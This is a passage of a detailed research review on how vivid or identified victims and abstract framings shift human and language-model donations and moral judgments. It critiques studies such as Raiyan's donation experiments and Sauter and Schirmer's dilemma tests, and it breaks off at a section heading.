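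This replication differed from the original in several ways. The money was hypothetical and capped at $5, which many participants chose, whereas the original let students name any sum. The children's faces were slightly distorted to protect their privacy, and the original researchers had advised against using those pictures. The procedure was still sensitive enough to detect a modest effect, since participants offered less when the text introduced the children as Russian than when it introduced them as American (d = 0.24).

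Its estimate of the effect of identifying a single child was d = −0.05 (95% interval −0.23 to 0.13). The interval excludes the original effect of 0.62 but includes the meta-analysis's estimate of 0.10.

More vivid details have not reliably increased donations either. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies, with 7,996 participants, that varied the pictures and personal stories in charity appeals. One appeal asked for Christmas presents for twenty poor kindergarten children, and the most detailed version described four-year-old Laura, whose parents could barely pay for rent and food. Details like these changed people's feelings but did not raise hypothetical donations. In an appeal about childhood cancer, a letter from parents to their dead child produced stronger emotions but smaller donations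 than a description of the hospital's work.

Hypothetical money can't explain all of these failures. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam, in which the effect did not hold up in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. However, Majumder and colleagues list mixed findings, including a large study of real appeals in which adding a photo raised donations.

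People probably give slightly more in response to some identified victims, particularly photographed children, but there is no good evidence for a general effect nearly as large as the one found with Rokia. The finding that teaching people about the bias makes them less generous is even less certain, because it depends on an effect that the larger replication did not reproduce.

### Larger numbers of victims

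Scope insensitivity remains a separate problem after the replications. If people offer $2.75 for one child and $2.72 for eight, the number of children has almost no effect on their offers, whether or not names and pictures do.

Psychologists describe several ways concern can fail to keep up with the number of lives at stake. In *psychophysical numbing*, total concern still rises with the number, but each additional life adds less than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for instance, 100 deaths would produce 10 units of concern and 10,000 deaths only 100. *Compassion fade* is more extreme, because total concern falls as the number rises.

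*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 1997) is the standard study of numbing. It asked people about aid for refugee camps. As summarised in *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues), people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Another experiment asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. The number rose elevenfold while the proportion fell from 60% to 34%, so people were following neither a fixed number of lives nor a fixed proportion.

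Such preferences are hard to justify. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* points out that knowing some people can't be helped should not make anyone less willing to help the rest.

Västfjäll and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that feelings and donations may begin to fall when a second child is in need. Describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline. But Majumder and colleagues list one experiment in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and another in which three adults received more help than one. These results don't fit a general law that compassion falls from the second victim onwards.

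Part of the explanation may be that a number is hard to judge by itself. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) illustrates this with an earlier study of second-hand dictionaries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a pristine one with 5,000 entries than for one with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, because they could judge each against the other. Similarly, when people saw only one appeal, their willingness to donate was no higher for saving 200 polar bears than for saving 100, but when they saw both, it was almost twice as high for saving 200.

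Erlandsson ran ten experiments of this sort on medical projects, with 9,187 participants. Some compared three identified patients with three unidentified ones, and others compared one identified patient with three unidentified ones. Participants did not prefer saving fewer identified patients over more unidentified ones, although they did prefer saving fewer lives now over more lives later.

A related method asks people how much they would give to one child before asking about the whole group. In the Christmas appeal, Moche and colleagues found that asking about one child first nearly doubled the average amount offered for the twenty children. By contrast, the lesson in the Rokia experiment had only reduced giving to the individual.

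The number of victims can also affect how people judge wrongdoing. In *A sorrow shared is a sorrow halved* (2016), people read about an unethical act that had hurt either one person or several. Those who read about several victims wanted to punish the perpetrator less and awarded each victim less compensation. Lower compensation for each victim could still add up to a larger total, but hurting more people should not lead to a lighter punishment. In another experiment, the participants themselves were deceived. Those who thought they were the only victim judged the deception more immoral than those who knew that others had been deceived too.

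### Abstract questions and concrete cases

Philosophers have found another kind of shift by comparing a general question with a particular case. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described a universe in which everything, including every human decision, is completely caused by what happened before it. One group answered the abstract question of whether a person in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no.

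Another group read about Bill, who lives in the same universe and is attracted to his secretary. He burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with the secretary. In this group, 72% said Bill is fully morally responsible.

These two answers conflict, unlike a verdict on one factory and a rule for all factories. If Bill is responsible, then it is possible for a person in that universe to be responsible. Each participant answered only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 72 + 86 − 100 = 58% of people would have given incompatible answers if asked each question separately.

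The two questions differ in more than abstraction, because Bill's story includes a name, a motive and a horrifying crime. A follow-up experiment described two particular men, one who rapes a stranger and one who cheats on his taxes. In the determined universe, 64% of participants held the rapist fully responsible, but only 23% held the tax cheat fully responsible. Naming a person and describing a particular case was evidently not enough to produce a high rate of blame.

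Nichols and Knobe leaned towards the view that strong emotion distorts how people apply their own theory of responsibility. Feltz and Cova (2014) later pooled studies of this question in *Moral Responsibility and Free Will* and concluded that judgments of responsibility are largely unaffected by emotional reactions. So emotion may explain only a small part of the gap between the abstract question and Bill's case. People might also accept the premise of a universe without free choice when the question is abstract, but drop it when they picture an ordinary man planning a murder.

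The same conflict arises in courts, which sometimes assess a law through a concrete case and sometimes through the general issue behind it. Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal Decision-Making and the Abstract/Concrete Paradox*, gave both kinds of question to lay people and professional judges. In both groups, answers to the concrete question sometimes contradicted answers to the abstract one, so legal training does not reliably remove the shift. The shift occurred with both broad principles, such as human dignity, and narrow rules, and it was largest among people with high empathy. When participants considered both forms, they showed no single pattern in how they resolved the conflict, so it is unclear which verdict people would stand by.

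### Distance in time and between people

*Construal-level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that people think more abstractly about events that are distant in time, space or social connection. It therefore predicts that people judging a distant act will focus more on the moral principle at stake and less on details that might excuse someone.

In *Judging Near and Distant Virtue and Vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) found that participants judged acts such as eating one's dead dog more harshly when they imagined them from a greater distance in time or from a more distant social perspective. Participants also judged good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more favourably when they imagined them from a greater distance in time.

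In *Construal Levels and Moral Judgment*, Gong and Medin (2012) repeated the earlier work and also prompted people directly to think in concrete or abstract terms. They reached the opposite conclusion, that concrete thinking made moral judgments more extreme.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the matter with four larger experiments. They found no systematic effect of distance in time. Social distance had the effect Eyal and colleagues had predicted, but directly prompting abstract or concrete thinking had the effect Gong and Medin had found. Distance and abstraction therefore do not seem interchangeable, and a tester who moves the factory deaths to another country or decade is not simply making the description more abstract. The theory also does not reliably predict whether a more abstract description will make a model harsher or more lenient.

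### What "human-like" can mean

Whether a model shows the human effect depends heavily on which human result it is compared with. A d of 0.30 would be about a third of the effect in the first Rokia experiment, but three times the average in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. Majumder and colleagues did not find the effect.

Effects are easier to compare between models and people as a share of the available money than as d, because d also depends on how much the answers vary, and one model's answers may vary far less than those of many people. In the first Rokia experiment, the gap was 33% of the $5 that each donor had. In the online replication, the single identified child received less than the unidentified one, by 2% of the $5.

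Testing each description in a separate conversation also matches the original experiments more closely than putting both in one. Using one conversation resembles showing a person two appeals side by side, which often weakens or reverses the effect in people. A model's training data may also include accounts of the Rokia experiment, and the model could reproduce the published result because the prompt resembles them.

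The best way to get a human baseline would be to give people and models the same texts at the same time, with enough people to detect a small effect. Without that baseline, a tester can report that a model gives 20% more to a named child than to children described by a matched statistic, but not that the difference is human-like.

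## Donation experiments: a named child or a statistic

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, April 2026) is the most extensive search for the identifiable victim effect in language models. It reports ten experiments on 16 models from nine organisations, with 51,955 usable answers. In each experiment, a model decides how much of an imaginary $5 to give away. The models often gave different amounts to a named child and to a famine described in figures. Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as large in models as in humans, and that training models to please people makes it stronger, but the paper's tables give little support to either conclusion.

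### The basic comparison

The prompt closely follows the human experiment with Rokia. The model reads that it has "just earned $5.00 for completing a survey" and can give any of it to Save the Children. It then reads either a few lines about a hungry child or the paragraph of famine figures, and picks a whole-dollar donation from $0 to $5. It also rates its reactions, such as how upsetting the situation is, and briefly explains its choice.

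Each text came in five versions. The versions about a named child used different children, so some replaced Rokia with Moussa, a nine-year-old boy in Niger, or Fatou, a five-year-old girl in Malawi. Each prompt ran three times at *temperature* 0 and ten times at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

In the first experiment, models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics, a difference of $0.27 (d = 0.223). The models differed a great deal, as this selection from Raiyan's results shows:

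| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | not reported | 0.41 |
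| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

The results at both ends of this range are uncertain. Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect, but the breakdown by temperature contains only 35 of its answers. GPT-5.2 favoured the statistics overall but the named child at temperature 0, and GPT-OSS-120B switched in the opposite direction. Raiyan suggests that random sampling reveals tendencies that don't appear in the most likely answer.

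A simpler explanation is that there are very few separate answers. At temperature 0.7, thirteen models have 100 answers each, 50 for each text. All 26 averages are exact multiples of $0.20, though fifty whole-dollar answers could easily average $4.18 or $4.22. This would be expected if each model gave the same answer all ten times it read a given version. The reported spreads fit this too. If LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave $5 after three versions of the statistics and $3 after the other two, ten times each, its average would be $4.20 and its d 1.14, exactly as reported.

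The software may have stored one answer and reused it, or the models may have been that consistent. Either way, the 50 answers contain about as much information as five. LLaMA's gap of $0.80 at this temperature then has a standard error of roughly $0.49, so it could easily depend on which five versions the tester wrote. Raiyan describes the repeats as replicates, not independent observations, but the p-values for individual models are about what one gets by treating every repeat as independent.

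The overall average is also uncertain. Raiyan reports that it comes from 3,726 answers, and splits the same number of answers by temperature in an appendix. The named child receives $3.62 at temperature 0 and $3.52 at 0.7, and the statistics receive $3.32 and $3.40. Combining these gives about $3.55 for the named child and $3.38 for the statistics, a gap of $0.17 and a d of about 0.13. Weighting the 16 models equally doesn't reproduce the published averages either, since it gives $3.98 and $3.68.

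The p-value offers a clue. For two groups of equal size, the test statistic for a d of 0.223 would be

t ≈ d√N / 2 = 0.223 × √3,726 / 2 ≈ 6.8

This corresponds to a p-value of about one in a hundred billion. Raiyan reports two in a million, which would result from about 1,850 answers. The published average may therefore cover only half the data.

A d of 0.223 is about twice the average of 0.10 that Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis found in people, but 0.13 is close to it. On any of these calculations, the gap is between 3% and 6% of the available $5, compared with 33% in the original Rokia experiment. A somewhat larger d than in people would not be unusual for a model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications of dozens of psychology experiments in which models often produced larger effects than people, and significant effects where the original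 study had found none.

### Two different outcomes

Even a well-established gap in this experiment would not be a description shift, because a hungry girl and a famine affecting millions are different outcomes. The prompt is also inconsistent about where the money goes. Its opening says donations will relieve the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but the Rokia text says they will go to a girl in Mali, in West Africa. The figures also lack the Rokia text's promise that a gift will help.

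A matched version would keep the programme, the country and the promised benefit the same. Both texts could say that $5 pays for a week of meals for one malnourished seven-year-old in Mali. One would then describe a particular girl, and the other would give the number of such children the programme feeds each year and say that the gift will help one of them.

The prompts in Experiments 2 to 10 told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should "answer naturally and honestly as a person would". A model that follows this instruction may donate what it predicts a person would donate, which may differ from what it would recommend to a charity.

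Such instructions can have a large effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave models a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people state an obviously wrong answer before the participant responds. GPT-OSS-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt described a replication of Asch's experiment, the model went along in 83% of trials, sometimes stating the right answer and then overriding it. Two LLaMA models almost never conformed under either prompt. Bose did not test donations, but GPT-OSS-120B has the second-largest effect in Raiyan's first experiment.

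Donations also depend on the role the model is given. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model sharing money with another player gave away an average of 49.1% in the role of a generous person and 22.1% as a selfish one, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. That difference is several times larger than the average gap between donations for Rokia and for the statistics.

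Raiyan's first experiment also included prompts with no role and prompts in which the model advised someone else, but the results don't separate the answers by role, so they don't show how much the role matters. The adviser's answers would be the most useful to see separately, since they come closest to how a charity or a donor would use a model.

### Telling models about the bias

In the second experiment, some models first read the Baby Jessica lesson from *Sympathy and callousness*. Without the lesson, models gave $0.36 more to the named child than in response to the statistics. With it, the gap was $0.54, because donations in response to the statistics fell by $0.18 while donations to the named child stayed the same.

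This result is nearly the reverse of the human one, although Raiyan describes it as a close match. The lesson made people give less to Rokia, which almost closed the gap between what they gave to her and what they gave in response to the statistics. The two results are alike only in that total giving fell. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, did respond as people had, giving less to the named child but no less in response to the statistics.

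Raiyan's summary of possible remedies lists the lesson as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, which conflicts with this result. The 0.35 is close to the gap in dollars without the lesson, while the 0.19 matches the size (d) of the fall in donations to the statistics. The entry therefore seems to combine two different quantities, so the detailed results are more reliable.

When asked directly, the models correctly defined the identifiable victim effect 94.5% of the time. Raiyan calls their failure to act on this knowledge a "bias blind spot". But the lesson about the effect only describes how people react, and the models were told to react as a person would. A model that follows both has no reason to close the gap between the named child and the statistic, and might even widen it.

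The third experiment was a better test of whether models would correct the bias when asked. One of its three passages described favouring identifiable victims as irrational and instructed the model to be consistent and put money where it does the most good. The effect was still 0.27 after this passage, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 after the two that only described the bias, and the differences between the three were not significant. The instruction to be consistent raised donations overall. Every group read a passage, so the experiment can't show whether any of the passages reduced the effect. The model also had no easy way to be consistent, because it saw only one of the two causes and had no donation to the other to compare with.

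In the fifth experiment, models first solved five arithmetic problems or described in one word their feelings about things such as a newborn kitten. They gave the named child $3.35 after the feeling task and $2.84 after the arithmetic, while their response to the statistics hardly changed. This resembles the human pattern. Raiyan says that arithmetic cuts the effect by 84%, but that figure is relative to the feeling task. The experiment had no group that did neither task, so the reduction from a model's ordinary behaviour is unknown.

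Other experiments can't provide that baseline because their results are inconsistent. Three of them include almost the same comparison, with the participant role and no lesson, task or request to reason. The gap was $0.36 in the second experiment, $0.16 in the fourth and $0.17 in the sixth. Many of the changes that Raiyan attributes to remedies are no larger than the differences between these results.

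### Both causes at once

The fourth experiment compared models that saw one cause with models that saw both. Raiyan reports that seeing both halves the effect, from 0.14 to 0.07. But 0.07 is the difference between donations when the named child appeared alone and donations when both causes appeared together, not the difference between the two causes when they appeared together.

When models saw both causes and had $5 to divide, they gave $2.47 to Rokia and $1.28 to a general fund for the food crisis, and kept the rest. This $1.19 gap is about seven times the $0.16 gap between models that saw only Rokia and models that saw only the fund. On this measure, seeing both causes made the preference for Rokia much stronger, whereas in people it often weakens or reverses the preference.

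The two measures are not directly comparable. A model that gives $3 to each cause when shown them separately can't give $3 to both from a total of $5, and it may concentrate its gift where the result is visible. The instruction and the answer form also put Rokia first, and models often favour the first option in a list.

Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that a test's format can reverse its result. The study gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models favoured ethnic minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side. Models asked to divide $10,000 overwhelmingly split it equally when the requests differed only in the claimant's name. The gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121 when the stories also differed, which made the purpose of the test less obvious.

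All of Lukk's claimants had names, so the study doesn't measure the effect of naming someone. But it suggests that a model shown two nearly identical appeals together may treat them equally because the comparison is obvious. A test with one description per conversation is more likely to show what the model does in ordinary use, where nobody presents the matching case.

### Reasoning before giving

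The sixth experiment asked models to think step by step in one of three ways, or gave no such instruction. Standard reasoning nearly tripled the effect:

| Reasoning instruction | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| About victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan proposes that each sentence of reasoning makes the next more emotional, so sympathy for the child builds up before the model names an amount. The study did not analyse the models' reasoning to check this, and it is doubtful because the prompt required a fixed format that began with the donation and ended with a brief explanation. A model that followed the format wrote the amount first, so its visible explanation could not have influenced it. Sympathy could still have built up in models that reason in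 a separate stage before they reply.

The "standard" instruction was to think carefully and also to consider the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and "the most effective use of charitable dollars". Only the Rokia text includes a promise that the gift will make a difference, so a model that considers impact has a good reason to give her more. This would explain why donations to the named child rose by $0.26 while those to the statistics rose by only $0.01. A matched pair with the same promised benefit in both texts could distinguish this explanation from growing sympathy.

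The utilitarian instruction mentioned lives saved per dollar and total welfare. It removed the gap by raising donations in response to the statistics by $0.40 and donations to the named child by only $0.15. It therefore made models more consistent without making them less generous, which the lesson given to people had failed to do. But because the instruction specified which considerations should decide the matter, the result shows that models can follow a utilitarian instruction, not whether they would reach the same answer by thinking longer on their own.

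Individual models differed widely here too. Under standard reasoning, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct had an effect size of d = 6.37, because it gave the named child $5 almost every time and its answers barely varied. GPT-OSS-20B gave more in response to the statistics than to the named child (d = −1.10).

### From one victim to three million

The seventh experiment varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. The average donation fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but a fall in the total amount given is compassion fade. The number of children explained only about 6% of the variation in donations, and none of it for Qwen3 235B and Granite 3.3 8B.

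The one-child text names the child, a six-year-old called Amara, while the example for 100,000 refers only to "children". The fall in donations between one victim and many may therefore be partly due to the missing name and age. Some versions added a comparison, for example that 100,000 children would fill a large football stadium. This raised donations at the two highest numbers but did not remove the decline.

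Raiyan says that a rational donor would give more as the number of victims grows, but that depends on what the money does. If $5 buys a week of meals for one child, it buys the same meals whether ten children or three million are hungry. A donor who cares about how much good their gift does could reasonably give the same amount each time. The larger famine's far greater need is a reason for governments and charities to spend more in total, but it doesn't necessarily make each $5 gift more useful. Giving less in the larger famine is harder to justify, though a donor might suspect that a small gift is more likely to finish rescuing one child than to make progress against a national crisis.

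The comparison of one child with eight has the same problem. Kogut and Ritov set the same total cost for one child as for eight, but Raiyan's version says only that the children may die without "adequate funding". Readers would naturally assume that treating eight children costs about eight times as much. Raiyan calls the nearly identical donations to one fully described child and to eight "perfect quantity neglect", but a donor who understands the numbers could make the same donations.

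A fair test needs a larger benefit for the same money. Alexander and Kling (2026) built one in *Validity Without Ground Truth* from a survey about water quality. Six models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. One policy delivered everything another did and more, so it was worth at least as much. A survey participant who would pay less for it might have odd preferences, but an adviser who recommends paying less has made a mistake.

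Nearly all the models passed that comparison. They did worse when the area grew from the household's own watershed to a region about 25 times as large that included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the larger area less in five of eight comparisons. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. The comparisons involved clean water rather than lives, but the results suggest that Raiyan's findings on numbers may not hold for newer models.

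The same study shows why testers can learn very little from a model that always gives the maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first answers, even at a tax of $3,000 a year for a household with an income of $75,000. When asked instead to name the highest acceptable tax, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, so its constant yes was partly a result of how the question was asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave $5 on every trial of Raiyan's first experiment, and they too might have distinguished between the causes if they had had $100 to give. Excluding these two models raises the average d from 0.223 to 0.265.

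Showing each number of victims in a separate conversation may also hide some of a model's sensitivity to that number. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how they would feel about winning or losing various sums of money. They fitted a curve in which the rating grows as the sum raised to some power ρ. With one sum per prompt, ρ was about 0.16 to 0.20 for Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano, so a sum ten times as large raised the rating by only about half. With all the sums in one prompt, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, so a sum ten times as large multiplied the rating by seven to ten. Nobody seems to have tested this with victims, but if the same pattern holds, a model could look insensitive to the number of victims only because it had no other number to compare it with.

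### Names, ages and life stories

The ninth experiment added details one at a time, so it comes closest to showing which ones matter. Adding the age raised donations by $0.38, the largest step. Adding the child's sex, name and home town then lowered donations to $3.27, and a full life story raised them to $3.62.

Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that a list of attributes makes the child seem like a data point. The dip is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a name makes a victim more moving. The rise after the age was added is also ambiguous, because one of the paper's two accounts of the experiment gives the first description as "a person in need". If that account is correct, adding the age also revealed that the person was a child.

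The full story also adds more than identity. Besides Rokia's braids and her games with her brother, it includes her weight, 28 pounds, which shows how ill she is. A tester could separate the effect of identity from the effect of knowing how ill she is by including the weight in every version. Until someone does, the experiment gives some evidence that details other than names raise donations, but none that names do.

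Details also increased donations to groups. In the eighth experiment, full descriptions raised the average donation from $3.33 to $3.59 for one child and from $3.13 to $3.59 for eight. This is another difference from Kogut and Ritov's original human study, which found almost no benefit from describing the eight children.

Raiyan attributes about a third of the effect of description to the feelings models report, mostly distress. The statistical method assumes that distress comes before the donation, but the answer form put the donation first and the ratings after it. A model that has just written "$5" may rate its distress highly to match. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, models' ratings of how they would feel did not reliably predict their choices better than the sums of money did.

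The tenth experiment found by far the largest gaps. It compared children in the United States, Moldova and Mali, and models gave $1.00 to $1.20 more when the text described a named child than when it gave statistics for the same place. But the prompt invited models to pay for "the medical treatment described below", and only the texts about a named child describe a patient receiving treatment. The statistical texts give rates of poverty and numbers of sick children. Models asked to fund a treatment may well give less when the text doesn't mention one.

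Among the named children, Emily in Appalachia received $4.08 and Rokia in Mali $3.80. Raiyan interprets this as a modest bias towards victims culturally closer to an American audience, and notes that most of it comes from GPT-OSS-20B. The children's medical details differ slightly, since Emily weighs 35 pounds and Rokia 28. This makes the bias look slightly worse, because the child who seems more severely malnourished received less.

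### Whether training makes the effect stronger

Raiyan's main explanation for the differences between models is that training on human ratings rewards warm, sympathetic answers and so amplifies the effect. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly one comparison, between LLaMA 3 70B Instruct (d = 1.38) and its base model (d = 0.47).

In dollars, the two models barely differ. The instruction-tuned model gave the named child $0.99 more than the statistics, and the base model gave $0.86 more. The ds differ because the base model's answers were much more scattered:

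instruction-tuned: d = 0.99 / 0.72 ≈ 1.38

base: d = 0.86 / 1.83 ≈ 0.47

Training clearly made the answers more uniform and more generous, but it hardly changed the gap between donations for the named child and for the statistic. The effect of training on this gap might be larger than the results show, because the $5 limit could have kept the instruction-tuned model from giving the named child even more.

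The smaller LLaMA pair doesn't help isolate the effect of training on human ratings, because the instruction-tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan also points out that GPT-OSS-120B shows a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B, but those models differ in size and both are instruction-tuned, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human ratings either. Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train their models in different ways. Raiyan accepts that differences other than human ratings may explain some of the results.

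The results only partly support the other part of the explanation, that models trained to reason reverse the effect. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave slightly or clearly more in response to the statistics, but GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4, which also reason before answering, favoured the named child. Claude Opus 4.6 gave $3.00 to both causes at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at temperature 0.

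Models that reason can also be sensitive to emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide a sum of between $5 and $15 with another player. After the researchers induced sadness, models that reasoned gave more than they did in a neutral condition, and did so more consistently than models that did not reason.

### Later models

No independent replication of Raiyan's comparison seems to have appeared by early December 2026, nor have results on the same prompts for models released since April. The closest later work, *BAIT* (2026), tests whether models can identify passages in news stories that might bias a reader, including the use of one named victim to support a claim without wider evidence. A model could do well on this test and still give more to Rokia, since the models in Raiyan's second experiment showed the effect despite having information about it.

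A replication would take little work, because Raiyan has published the prompts and the code. It would need to use many more versions of each text, with fewer repeats per version, and to keep the country, charity and promised benefit the same in both descriptions. Running it without the participant role, and with a budget well above $5, would also show whether the models that always gave the maximum have any preference.

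## Moral dilemmas with vivid suffering added

The donation texts about Rokia and the famine describe different outcomes. Sauter and Schirmer changed much less in their experiment, published in March 2026. They altered a few words in moral dilemmas, for example by adding the victims' screams, and kept the available actions the same. Across 22 instruction-tuned models, these changes typically made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. Adding vivid suffering produced an average shift of about six points, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the vividness.

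### One dilemma in four versions

The dilemmas come from an existing collection, MoralChoice, in which each one challenges a rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, wrote up to three altered versions of each dilemma, and Sauter and Schirmer reviewed them by hand. They ended up with 302 dilemmas, 138 of which have an emotional version. This is the hostage dilemma, slightly shortened:

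| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A gang is holding a group of hostages at an unknown location. Nothing can save them except killing the gang's leader. |
| Emotional | The same, plus "their terrified screams and desperate pleas for help breaking through the recording" |
| Consequentialist | The same, plus a clause that killing him "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" |
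| Relational | The same, but the hostages are "your family" |

In every version, the model chooses between killing the leader and refusing to kill him.

Two of the changes alter the facts. The consequentialist clause adds future crimes and suggests that the hostages would otherwise die, whereas a reader of the original might expect a long captivity. The relational version changes who is in danger, and many moral theories allow or require people to do more for their own family. The emotional version comes closest to redescribing the same situation, since most readers would already assume that hostages are frightened.

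Even so, it doesn't test whether a model treats individuals and totals alike, because both texts refer to "a group of hostages", without a name or a number. The texts differ in how much detail they give about one side of the choice. The more detailed one describes the hostages' screams, but not how the leader would die or who would mourn him. In the factory example, this would be like describing a child's asthma attack in detail while leaving out the worker who would lose his home if the factory closed.

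The side described vividly probably determines the direction of the shift. Sauter and Schirmer cite research in which people were less willing to break a rule when the harm this would do was described vividly, and more willing when the suffering it would relieve was described vividly. All the emotional versions describe the suffering that rule-breaking would relieve, so a model that gave more weight to whichever side had more detail would shift towards breaking the rule every time.

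### How far the verdicts moved

Each model answered every version sixty times, in separate conversations. A positive shift means the model became more willing to break the rule. On average, all 22 models shifted in that direction under all three changes.

Weighting each company's published average by its number of models gives a shift of about 10 points for the consequentialist version, 6 for the emotional one and 5 for the relational one. These figures cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three altered versions. In the full set, the emotional version produced a shift of 4.7 points for dilemmas about killing and 9.0 for dilemmas about depriving someone of freedom.

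In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" made some GPT-4 and Claude models switch from never choosing the rule-breaking action to always choosing it. In dilemmas about assisted death, however, descriptions of agony changed people's verdicts but had little effect on most models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training keeps the models' answers fixed on such topics, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

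Letting models reason first reduced the emotional shift only slightly, from 3.7 to 3.1 points for GPT-5.1 and from 6.8 to 6.3 for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning had a much larger effect in Raiyan's donation experiment, but the instruction there also mentioned the impact of the gift.

The shifts might occur only because longer or more upsetting texts make models less decided. Most models usually follow the rule in the original dilemmas, so answering at random would raise their average towards 50% and look like a shift towards rule-breaking. Refusals can have the same effect, since a question form with no valid answer counts as 0.5.

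The results for the three DeepSeek models show that this can't be the whole explanation. They chose the rule-breaking action 46.7% of the time in the original dilemmas. If they had tossed a coin for every answer to the emotional versions, the average would have risen by only 3.3 points. It actually rose by 6.9. OpenAI's models started at 29.2%, so indecision could in principle account for their rise of 8.2 points, but only if about two-fifths of their answers had become coin tosses:

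0.082 / (0.500 − 0.292) ≈ 0.39

That seems unlikely for models that usually give firm answers.

### People's answers to the same dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of each dilemma. Participants chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time in the original versions, and this rose by 12.2 points in the relational versions, 10.5 in the emotional ones and 8.3 in the consequentialist ones. Adding a personal tie therefore shifted people's choices the most, unlike in most models, where the largest shift came from stating the benefits explicitly.

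One possible reason is that models learn to follow stated arguments while people rely more on feeling. But the survey instructions were to go with gut feeling, which may have produced some of the difference. The sample was also narrow, since 86% of participants had a European cultural background and 71% were under 35.

Adding vivid suffering shifted people's verdicts by 10.5 points (95% interval 4 to 18) and models' verdicts by about 6 points on average. These results don't establish that vivid suffering moves people more than models, because the human interval includes the models' average and the two figures come from different sets of dilemmas.

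A stricter test of similarity is whether the dilemmas that shift people's verdicts most also shift models' verdicts most. For the emotional versions, the rank correlation between human and model shifts was 0.61 for OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and lower for the other 20 models, including 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.11 for GPT-5.1. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only the first two models reached that.

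Noise in the human data partly explains the low correlations. If the four versions were spread evenly across participants, about 33 people answered each one, so the human shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of roughly 12 points, which is larger than the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would correlate poorly with such noisy figures, so the low correlations are weak evidence that models and people differ.

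### The feelings of the person who acts

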